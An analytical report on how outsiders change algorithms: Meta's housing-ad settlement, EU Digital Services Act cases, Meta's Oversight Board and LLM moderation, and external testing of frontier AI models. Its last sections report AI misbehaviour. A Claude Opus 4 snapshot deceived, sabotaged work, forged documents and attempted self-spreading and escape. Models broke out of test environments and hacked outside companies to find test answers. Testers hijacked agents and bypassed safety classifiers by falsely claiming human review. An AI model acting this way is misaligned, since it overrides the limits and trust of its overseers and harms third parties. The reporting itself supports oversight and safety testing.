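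Guidehouse had a much stronger formal right to information than the Oversight Board. Meta had to provide anything necessary to verify its compliance, and a judge would settle any dispute. But Guidehouse did not have data on individual views, so it could not confirm that Meta had counted them correctly.

### What outsiders found

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label, so they used ads for other things, including golf and a hair product likely to appeal to Black women. They ran 36 pairs, each ad for one day on a budget of $20.

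In the 18 pairs that tested race, every ad run without the system had a variance above 10%. With the system, all 18 ads were below 10% and 15 were below 5%. The system made less difference in the 18 pairs that tested sex, because 15 of the ads run without it were already below 5%.

These results are somewhat circular, because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible audiences and estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the system switched on. The audiences of those ads would tend to be close to their own average. But ads with very different appeal ended up with similar audiences, which is hard to explain unless the system was working.

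The average ad reached 9.8% fewer people with the system on, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, so the system had reduced the gap partly by showing the ad less to everyone. Running a separate campaign for each group, with the budget split equally, reached more people in nearly every case. This suggests that the extra cost was avoidable, although Meta would have to split the budget itself because the settlement bars housing advertisers from targeting by race or sex.

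Imana and colleagues also noted that the targets count views rather than people. If half the eligible audience was male, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 views or a million. In a sample of political ads, which they used in place of housing ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. Meta could therefore meet its target for race while leaving most views uncorrected.

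There is no evidence that Meta neglected large ads. In Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 views did slightly better than the wider group, whereas neglect should have made them do worse. But that category includes every ad above 1,000 views, so we can't tell from it how the very largest ads did.

The most telling experiment concerned employment and credit ads. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to them, without court-approved targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label and measured how much of its audience was Black:

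- **No label:** 60–65%.
- **Labelled as employment or credit:** 55–60%.
- **Labelled as housing:** 43–44%.

Meta described the software as the same in all three areas, yet it had a large effect only where a court could enforce a target. The test showed a single ad to three audiences, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain. The result is still unusually direct evidence that legal compulsion, not just the availability of a technical fix, changed how the algorithm behaved.

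### When court supervision ended

The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026, but public reporting appears to have stopped long before then. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last covering the period to August 2024. Meta owed a compliance report every four months, so there should have been at least five more before the term ended.

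Some of the restrictions on advertisers outlasted the settlement. *Provision record*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that on 9 July 2026 Meta still required American housing advertisers to declare their ads. The declaration used to switch on the Variance Reduction System, but it also triggers limits on targeting, so the rule doesn't prove that the system is still running. Even if it is, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets.

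Anyone could find out by repeating the experiment with paired ads. The original 36 pairs had a combined budget of only $1,440.

### The Digital Services Act

The housing settlement applied to one kind of advertisement at one company. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes standing duties on all platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises them directly, and the Act gives it several ways to influence an algorithm:

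- **Risk assessments.** Every year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect, a platform must assess the risks from its design and algorithms, such as harm to minors or to elections. It must then reduce those risks, if necessary by changing its recommender system, which is the Act's term for a ranking system.
- **Audits.** An outside auditor must check the platform's compliance every year. If the auditor finds faults, the platform has a month to explain how it will fix them or why it won't follow the advice.
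- **Data access.** The Commission can demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works and how the company tested it. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also apply for internal data to study these risks.
- **Enforcement.** The Commission can order temporary measures in urgent cases, accept a company's commitments and make them binding, or fine it up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

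The risk assessment is the least certain of these to change an algorithm's behavior, because the company identifies its own risks and chooses its own remedies. A platform can describe the dangers of its feed in a long report without changing the feed. The auditor provides some protection, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor, as Meta did with Guidehouse.

The Commission's advantage over the Oversight Board is clearer in its power to demand documents. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and to preserve records of any further changes that year. Facebook had refused to answer comparable questions from the Board about how its feed had spread Donald Trump's posts, but X would risk a fine if it refused the Commission.

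### TikTok Lite

The Commission got a fast result from TikTok in 2024. That spring, TikTok released TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. TikTok launched the program without first giving the Commission a risk assessment, which the Act requires for features of this kind.

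On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok and said it was considering an order to suspend the rewards because they might be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it promised to withdraw the program from the EU permanently and not to introduce another program that would get around that promise. The Commission made these commitments legally binding 105 days after opening the case.

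Anyone with TikTok Lite could confirm that the rewards had gone, and the timing makes it almost certain that the Commission's threat was the reason. But the rewards program was new, had launched in only two EU countries and was easy to remove without changing the rest of the app, which went on recommending videos as before. The Commission also never had to prove that the rewards were addictive, because TikTok withdrew them before the Commission reached a finding.

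### Addictive design

Changing the recommender systems themselves has been much harder. The Commission began investigating TikTok's main app in February 2024. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law by failing to deal with the risks of its addictive design, including endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It thought TikTok might have to switch off endless scrolling after a time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok rejected the finding as entirely without merit.

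A preliminary finding doesn't oblige a company to change anything. The company can inspect the Commission's evidence, reply to it or offer commitments, and it can challenge a final decision in court. The Commission had taken two years to reach this preliminary stage. It opened a similar case against Meta in May 2024, and in January 2026 it widened an investigation of X to cover the platform's move to recommendations based on its Grok AI model.

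The Commission also took two years to issue its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025. The violations were misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. These were simpler to prove than harm from a ranking system, since an investigator can establish that an archive lacks required information without working out how the feed affects users.

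American states have obtained specific promises about design from Meta. Dozens of them sued the company in October 2023 over harm to young users. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, reports that Meta agreed in August 2026, during a federal trial, to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram. The changes include a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and hidden like counts by default. Stonelake (2026), in *Statement on Meta’s Landmark Settlement with the US Government*, also lists restrictions on night-time use and notifications, and the option of a chronological feed. Stonelake, a former Meta director who has sued the company herself, considers these changes more important than the money.

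Meta has six months to comply (Rijo, 2026, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*), so the deadline falls around the end of February 2027. The daily limit should be easy to verify, but its effect will depend on how many teenagers have it switched off or use accounts with a false age. Data on total time spent before and after the change would be more informative than confirmation that the limit exists.

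### Bits of Freedom and the feed that switched back

The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Meta offered such feeds on Facebook and Instagram. But if a user chose one and then closed the app or went to another part of it, Meta switched them back to the personalized feed.

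Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court in Amsterdam. On 2 October 2025, shortly before a national election, the court ruled that Meta must give users in the Netherlands a direct and easy way to choose a feed without profiling, and that its apps must remember their choice. The court considered constantly undoing the choice a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people or undermines their decisions. It gave Meta two weeks to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

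Meta said it would appeal. It argued that the Commission and other EU regulators should enforce the Act, because rulings by national courts would threaten the single European market. This argument has some merit, since courts in 27 countries could impose 27 different designs. But Bits of Freedom had obtained an order without waiting for the Commission, whose cases on feeds were taking years.

Compliance with the order was also easy to check from outside, because a user can select the feed, close the app and open it again without access to Meta's code. But the financial threat was weak. The maximum penalty equals about 20 minutes of Meta's revenue at its 2024 rate, so Meta could afford to pay while it appealed if it found the personalized feed valuable enough.

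The Dutch ruling leaves the personalized ranking system as it is but makes it easier to avoid. It is unclear how much users gain from avoiding it. In a large experiment during the 2020 American election, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. However, the researchers assigned them the feed, and people who choose one may respond differently.

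The drop in time spent also gives Meta a commercial reason to make the alternative inconvenient. If the feed kept switching back, Meta could say it offered the option while few people kept using it. A rule that only requires a platform to offer a choice is therefore easy to satisfy formally. The Amsterdam court also specified how long the choice had to last.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also make a company stop using an algorithm. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system compared customers with a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, and made thousands of false matches. Over five days, it produced more than 900 alerts for the same person in more than 130 stores across the country. Employees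 followed, searched or accused innocent customers, and false alerts were more common in stores in mostly Black or Asian neighborhoods.

The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected, along with any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

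Deleting the data alone would not be enough, because a trained model retains what it learned from the data, and removing the influence of particular images is difficult without retraining. An order to delete the model also takes away the benefit of collecting the data improperly, and losing an expensive model may deter a company more than a fine.

An order to delete a model has a more certain effect than a request to improve a classifier, because a deleted model can't make mistakes. But proving that no copy survives is hard, and the company could train a replacement if the order doesn't forbid it. Deletion also removes any benefit the model provided. That was a small loss at Rite Aid, where the system seems to have worked badly, but deleting Meta's hate speech classifiers because they wrongly removed some posts would leave far more abuse online.

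The order also came more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using face recognition in 2020. The company closed its last stores in 2025, with about three years of the ban left.

### The price of compulsion

Legal action is often slow. Seven years passed between ProPublica's report on housing ads and Meta's deadline for meeting its full targets. Some of this delay comes from legal procedure and is justified, because a company should be able to contest the evidence before a government redesigns its product. But recommender systems change constantly, so a regulator may rule on a version the company has already replaced. The Oversight Board's 90-day target is short by comparison, though its recommendations about software can also take years to carry out.

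Companies may also respond to a new law by withdrawing a service. Since 2025, an EU regulation has required labels on political ads and restricted how advertisers can target them. Meta considered the requirements unworkable and the law unclear, and in October 2025 it stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU (Meta, *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025). Politicians and campaign groups can still post on Meta's platforms, but they can't pay to reach people who don't follow them. This probably hurts small groups more than well-known parties. The regulation did not ban these ads, and Meta has an interest in blaming it, but legislators still have to consider that a company may find it cheaper to drop lawful ads than to comply.

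A more serious danger is that officials will use their power over algorithms to suppress opinions they dislike. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, the European commissioner then responsible for the Digital Services Act, wrote to Elon Musk hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton reminded Musk of his duty to limit the spread of harmful content and mentioned the Commission's open investigations. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues, and it took no action over the interview. But a platform that faces a fine of up to 6% of its revenue may comply with such a warning without knowing whether it is official.

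Governments can also put pressure on platforms without using legal powers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to a congressional committee in August 2024 that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, including humor and satire. Two states and five social media users challenged such contacts in *Murthy v. Missouri*, but the Supreme Court rejected their challenge in June 2024. The majority held that they lacked standing to sue, partly because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts. Platforms had begun restricting similar posts before many of the contacts. It is also hard to show that the Oversight Board's recommendations cause the changes that follow them.

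Public orders that give reasons and can be appealed are safer than private requests, because outsiders can see what the government wanted and a court can overturn the order. Orders are also safer when they don't require anyone to judge what people say. The formula for housing ads does not depend on the opinions an ad expresses, and a feed that keeps the user's choice treats all political views alike. An order to reduce the spread of misinformation is much riskier, because somebody first has to decide what is false.

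## Whether changes last

Even court-enforced changes can expire, as Meta's targets for housing ads did in June 2026. Voluntary changes have less protection. Police were testing face recognition on Axon's body cameras six years after Axon promised to hold off on the technology, and Twitter abolished its advisory council by email. Meta's Oversight Board has lasted since 2020, but in January 2025 Meta rewrote many of the rules and practices that the Board had spent four years examining.

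### The overhaul of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second term began, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would restrict less speech. He said its earlier efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. Meta replaced its fact-checking program in the United States with community notes. It also dropped its rules against calling gay people mentally ill and women "household objects or property".

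The change to automated detection probably affected more posts than the new wording did. Meta now aimed its classifiers at terrorism, child sexual exploitation, fraud and other severe violations, and would wait for a user to report less serious ones. It also raised the level of confidence its systems needed before they removed anything, which meant fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations. Relying on reports can also miss violations, because nobody may report an insult in a group whose members all agree with it.

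Meta did not ask the Board for a policy opinion before the announcement, and the charter did not require it to. It had asked for one in 2022, when considering whether to relax its rules on COVID-19 misinformation.

The Board published its first decisions to address the overhaul in April 2025. In the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it objected that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. The Board also made 17 recommendations, some about the overhaul and others about older problems. Among other things, it asked Meta to:

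- assess how the new rules on hateful conduct affected immigrants, LGBTQ people and countries outside the West, and report on its progress every six months;
- find out whether cutting back automated detection did more damage in countries at war or in crisis;
- improve its enforcement against bullying, where some rules apply only if the victim reports the post;
- keep comparing community notes with fact-checking.

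Meta welcomed the decisions that left posts up or restored them and did not comment on those that ordered removals. It kept the overhaul in place.

The recommendation on community notes shows how little a request for evidence can achieve after a company has made its decision. The Board wanted to know how notes compared with fact-checkers' labels in speed, accuracy and number when false information endangered the public. At the end of 2025, Meta was still "assessing feasibility". It reported that contributors were reaching agreement faster but gave no figures, and it described notes and fact-checks as separate mechanisms. By then Meta had ended its fact-checking program in the United States, so a direct comparison there was no longer possible.

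Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) raises a different concern, that the Board was becoming more tolerant of harmful or discriminatory speech. If so, its standards might have moved along with Meta's. The April decisions are mixed evidence, and one batch of cases is too small to establish a trend. Of the nine posts that received full decisions, the Board let Meta leave up four, about transgender people and South Africa's apartheid-era flag. It ordered Meta to remove the other five, which attacked migrants or supported riots in Britain.

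### Which earlier changes survived

Several changes the Board had recommended outlasted the overhaul by at least a few months. One allows some posts that show non-consensual sexual touching to stay up behind a warning screen if they raise awareness of abuse. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), more than 15,000 posts met the new criteria in the three months from December 2024. The lesson that lets first-time offenders avoid a penalty and the relaxed rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" were also in effect in early 2025.

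These changes all allowed more speech or softened penalties. The overhaul had the same aim, so Meta had no obvious reason to undo them. Recommendations to find more hateful posts would be a harder test of whether changes last, because Meta had decided to look for fewer of them.

Meta could also withdraw its new rule on "shaheed" without users noticing, as long as the rule exists only in internal documents. By the end of 2025, Meta had changed its internal guidance but not the public text, and the Board had asked to see the updated public text before it would count the recommendation as implemented.

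A company can also weaken a change without reversing it. In September 2024, for example, Meta took its new AI label for content that people had only edited with AI and moved it into a menu, which users now have to open to see the label. A count of implemented recommendations would not show this weakening.

Some promises never led to changes. After a case about the war in Sudan, Meta partly agreed to build a tool for correcting notices that told users they had broken the wrong rule. It dropped the plan in 2025 because such mistakes were rare and it had other priorities. Meta did continue work on cross-check, its system of extra reviews for prominent users. Three years after the Board's opinion, Meta reported that its data systems could now produce the kind of error figures the Board had requested, but it was still validating them and had not decided how to publish them.

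### Who controls the Board

Meta chose the Board's first four co-chairs, then worked with them to select the other founding members. The Board now finds its own candidates, and its trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling.

Meta committed $130 million to the Board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it added $30 million to keep the Board running through 2027. BusinessWorld gives a larger figure for the same period, at least $35 million a year for three years, which probably includes money already in the trust. Meta has since extended its commitment by one year, to 2028.

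The trust owns a company that runs the Board's daily operations. In 2025 the Board's co-chairs joined that company's management. Stephen Neal, the chair of the trust, said this would bring strategy, budget and operations together. The change gives people who know the Board's work more say over how it spends money, but people who rule against Meta now also help manage a budget that depends on Meta's next contribution.

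Turner, writing for Meta, calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". Events after the overhaul give this claim some support. Meta did not cut the Board's funding after the April criticism, and co-chair Paolo Carozza told Reuters that the company was still sending cases at the usual rate.

The main criticism is that Meta still controls the Board's remit and the renewal of its funding. Amending the charter requires Meta's consent, so the Board cannot give itself power over ranking systems or chatbots. Meta can also stop referring cases to the Board and let its funding lapse. The current funding commitment ends before a three-year term begun in 2026 would. The trust protects the Board well against retaliation for a particular ruling, but much less well against a gradual loss of interest at Meta.

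### Language models replace reviewers

Meta's next big change was in how it applies its rules. In May 2025, WYSU (2025) quoted the company as saying that large language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI into moderation "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as language models.

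The change happened faster than that announcement suggested. By June, language models had taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to raise the share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied this and said the models did better work.

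Meta's published results are encouraging but narrow. Its new systems found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, all of which review teams had missed. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Neither result shows how well the systems handle satire, news reporting or posts that quote hatred to condemn it, which have caused many of the disputes before the Board.

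The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that, in a broader test, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that such a rapid change had too little oversight.

Both accounts could be true, because total errors can fall while one kind of error becomes more common. Suppose the reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them on posts about breast cancer. If the language model made 870 mistakes, 150 of them on such posts, it would make 13% fewer errors overall but three times as many on posts about breast cancer.

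### How a new model can lose an old correction

Whether a correction survives the replacement of a model depends on where engineers made it:

| Correction | Where it is stored | Effect of replacing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded rule | Policy text and internal guidance | Survives if the new model follows the current text |
| Retrained classifier | The old model's weights | Lost, unless engineers use the same examples to train or test the new model |
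| Adjusted threshold | A setting for the old model's scores | No longer valid, because another model's scores can mean something different |
| Image removed from a matching bank | The bank | Survives if Meta keeps using the bank |

The improvements to Meta's handling of breast cancer posts are particularly vulnerable to being undone because they relied on sending posts to human reviewers. If a language model now does that review, one automated system passes the posts to another, and the Board's recommendation did not cover the model that decides whether they stay up.

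According to heise online, Meta trained the new models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so they may also repeat reviewers' mistakes, as the older classifiers could. The Board's decisions could correct a few wrong examples, but they are too few to affect training much unless engineers give them extra weight.

During the transition, Meta also told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Tests of one model don't show how the other will treat the same post.

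Language models could also make some corrections easier. Engineers have to retrain a conventional classifier when a rule changes, but a language model can take the new rule as part of its instructions. If Meta uses its models this way, a new exception for satire could take effect in every language on the same day, and the Board's recommendations about wording would affect enforcement more directly. The model might still misapply the exception, so someone would have to test it.

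### The Board's response to language models

In 2024, the Board advised platforms to build human rights safeguards into automated tools early, because systems already operating on a massive scale are hard to overhaul. When Meta announced its plans in March 2026, Aswad and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that language models can be biased, produce false information and misinterpret humor or coded language. They called for regular audits of the models' real performance, independent oversight, and publication of Meta's test results across different cultures and conflict zones.

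The Board has not yet turned these demands into a finished set of principles. In October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. It asked the public how companies should audit LLMs used in moderation, when they should refer a post to a human reviewer, and how appeals should work.

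Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to the new system, so the Board may find problems before the system handles most reviews. But the Board was still collecting comments less than three months before Meta's target date for automating 90% of some reviews. Its guidance will probably arrive too late to influence that stage, though Meta could still use it to correct the system.

### What would make a change durable

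Software engineers use regression testing, a standard way to keep old faults from returning. When they fix a fault, they add the example that exposed it to a collection of tests that every later version has to pass. Meta could do this with the Board's cases. One post per case would not be enough, because a model can learn the right answer to one example without learning the principle. Each case would need many similar posts in several languages, and someone outside the engineering team would have to keep some of them secret.

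For example, a test might contain 200 breast cancer posts that Meta should leave up. If the old system wrongly removed 10 of them and the new one removed 30, Meta would delay the launch until it had fixed the problem, even if the new system made fewer errors overall. Cases that divided the Board would make poor tests, since a model shouldn't fail because its output differs from a narrow majority's decision.

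Meta tests its models before they make real decisions. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, setting accuracy benchmarks and monitoring performance after launch. These safeguards are useful, but Meta doesn't mention tests based on the Board's past cases or give the benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell whether a model could pass while repeating an old mistake.

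Repeated measurement would show whether a correction was still working. Meta regularly publishes figures for broad areas, but the most detailed data it has given the Board on particular recommendations usually cover a single period, as with the breast cancer posts. Comparisons over time also require a consistent method. In late 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said this was because changes to reviewers' training and the organization of their work had affected how they labelled the samples. Meta now plans to use AI to help measure violations as well. If it changes the measuring method and the moderation system together, it should apply the old and new methods to the same sample for a while to show which change moved the figures.

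Meta doesn't have to notify the Board before it reverses a change. It could promise 60 days' warning, the same time it has to answer a recommendation, before removing or replacing anything it had reported as complete. The promise would need an exception for emergencies. The Board couldn't stop the reversal, but it could publish an objection and ask for measurements while the old system was still running. The EU rule that makes Meta assess some new features before launch comes closest to such a requirement, but it doesn't specifically protect the Board's recommendations.

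The Board has funding that Meta cannot withdraw, but only until 2028. The trust would need about $875 million to pay for the Board permanently, assuming the Board costs $35 million a year and the trust can safely spend 4% of its assets annually. That is roughly two days of Meta's 2024 revenue. A permanent endowment would also protect a board that did its job badly, so the trustees would need the power to replace its leaders or close it.

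## External checks on frontier models so far

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and act on websites for one user. Outsiders who want to change its behavior have to consider more parts than a platform's rules and classifiers, and some parts are much easier to change than others.

### How developers set a model's behavior

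| Part | What it does | How the developer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sets the model's weights, first with a huge body of text and then with examples and ratings of answers | Trains the model further, which may also alter unrelated behavior |
| Written specification | Describes how the model should behave and guides its training | Rewrites the text, which does little until training or instructions reflect it |
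| System instructions | Tell the model how to act before it receives the user's request | Replaces the text, with immediate effect |
| Filters | Block some requests or answers, usually with separate classifiers | Retrains or adjusts the filters without touching the model |
| Monitoring | Looks for misuse by users or dangerous actions by the model, and may stop a task or close an account | Widens the coverage or changes what triggers a response |

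Some outsiders can change a model's behavior themselves. A business that builds a product on a model usually writes its own system instructions, and anyone can retrain a copy of a model whose weights the developer has published. Everyone else has to persuade or compel the developer, who decides where to repair the model even if they can prove that it fails.

A new filter might block weapon-making instructions that the model would still write without it. This protects the public as long as the filter works and everyone has to go through it. Further training can make the model itself less likely to answer, though it may also start refusing harmless requests. Both fixes can produce the same refusal, so an outside tester may not be able to tell which one was made.

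System instructions are the quickest to change. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system instructions, reversed it and started publishing the instructions. The public panels that OpenAI and Anthropic consulted mostly affected the written specification, while outside testers have had more influence on filters.

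### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception. Apollo examined an early snapshot of the model, saved during training. It gave the model a goal in a simulated workplace, often with instructions to pursue that goal "at any cost", and checked whether the model would deceive people or sabotage their work.

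The snapshot deceived people more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the deception was so frequent that, according to the system card Anthropic published with the model, Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks.)

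Anthropic did not release that snapshot. Its staff thought the main cause of the problem was that the model obeyed harmful system instructions too readily. While investigating, they found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with such instructions. They didn't think this fully explained the problem, and correcting it took several changes to the training.

The changes had a measurable effect. In one test, the system instructions told the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the released model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

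Apollo's share of the credit is uncertain because Anthropic had already seen much the same behavior in its own tests and might have fixed it anyway. Anthropic also had no results from Apollo for the final model. Based on its own tests of similar scenarios, it believed the final version would behave roughly like other released models. Apollo could have checked this by rerunning its original tests.

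A related problem was still largely present at release. When a scenario led the model to treat an escape from Anthropic's servers as already under way, it generally continued the escape. Anthropic had added training against this only very late. It considered the risk acceptable because the model rarely started such attempts and the company expected its security to stop them. Anthropic did not strictly defy Apollo's advice, which concerned only the snapshot, but Apollo had no power to delay the launch until it had examined the final model.

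### Repairs after government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described changes they had made as a result.

The fastest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in it. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

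Starting in May 2025, UK AISI spent several months looking for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, its internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also suspended its usual bans so the testers could keep going. The two teams met roughly once a week, and after each round OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI attacked them again.

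Testing of OpenAI's safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to repair the product or change how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that defeats the safeguards on many different requests. They also set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

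Anthropic let both institutes test the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One attack bypassed them just by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that another attack exposed a more general fault, and that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores directly, which is part of what Meta's Oversight Board had requested for Meta's classifiers.

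The case for attributing these changes to outsiders is fairly strong, because the testers supplied specific attacks and the companies made corresponding repairs. But the public evidence comes mainly from the companies. NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, said the companies had made concrete improvements as a result of CAISI's work. Both NIST and the UK AI Security Institute referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The institutes had seen the systems firsthand, but neither company's post gave success rates for the same set of attacks before and after the repairs.

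The companies also had good reason to cooperate, because a flaw that lets criminals take over a customer's accounts has no commercial value and fixing it doesn't require giving up a product. The tests provide little evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond if an institute asked for a change that made a model less profitable.

### Later tests and undetected incidents

Two system cards from 2026 show that testers could not always reach a conclusion or check a fix. In February, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo had found no severe misbehavior in preliminary tests. However, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without many more experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's endorsement.

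In April, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 described a universal jailbreak that UK AISI had developed in six hours against safeguards on hacking requests. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not confirm that the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. By the standard of Meta's Oversight Board, this would be a change the company reported without proof.

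Companies also invite reports from people who have no special access. After releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic started a program for security researchers to report possible ways around its hacking safeguards. This brings in more testers, but Anthropic still decides which reports to act on.

Testing before release can miss what models do inside a company or in a contractor's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these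 incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They support a bill that would license outside evaluators, so they have a stake in the argument. Their claim is slightly too strong for OpenAI's case, since Hugging Face had noticed suspicious activity itself, but nobody detected Anthropic's incidents when they happened.

OpenAI and Anthropic both extended their monitoring in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI widened its coverage. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring beyond high-risk tests and training to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It also asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to adopt a set of precautions. These testers need models with fewer restrictions to find dangerous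 abilities, but they can cause an incident if their own security fails.

### Bodies within company governance

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power over releases than any of these testers. It is a committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed the release. Kolter can attend the for-profit company's board meetings but is not a member of the board.

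There is no documented case of the committee using this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI did delay the release of a model with downloadable weights in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the delay without mentioning the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had asked for it. OpenAI's well-being council, by contrast, had no power to block adult mode, but its objections became public.

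Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Its trustees choose some of the company's directors and are supposed to have no financial stake in the company's success. By July 2026, directors appointed by the Trust held a majority on Anthropic's board, according to Yoshino and Lemos. Yoshino and Lemos, who were members of Meta's Oversight Board and were recommending a body more like it, criticized the Trust for not making its governing agreement public. They also noted that trustees served one-year terms and that shareholders could override the Trust.

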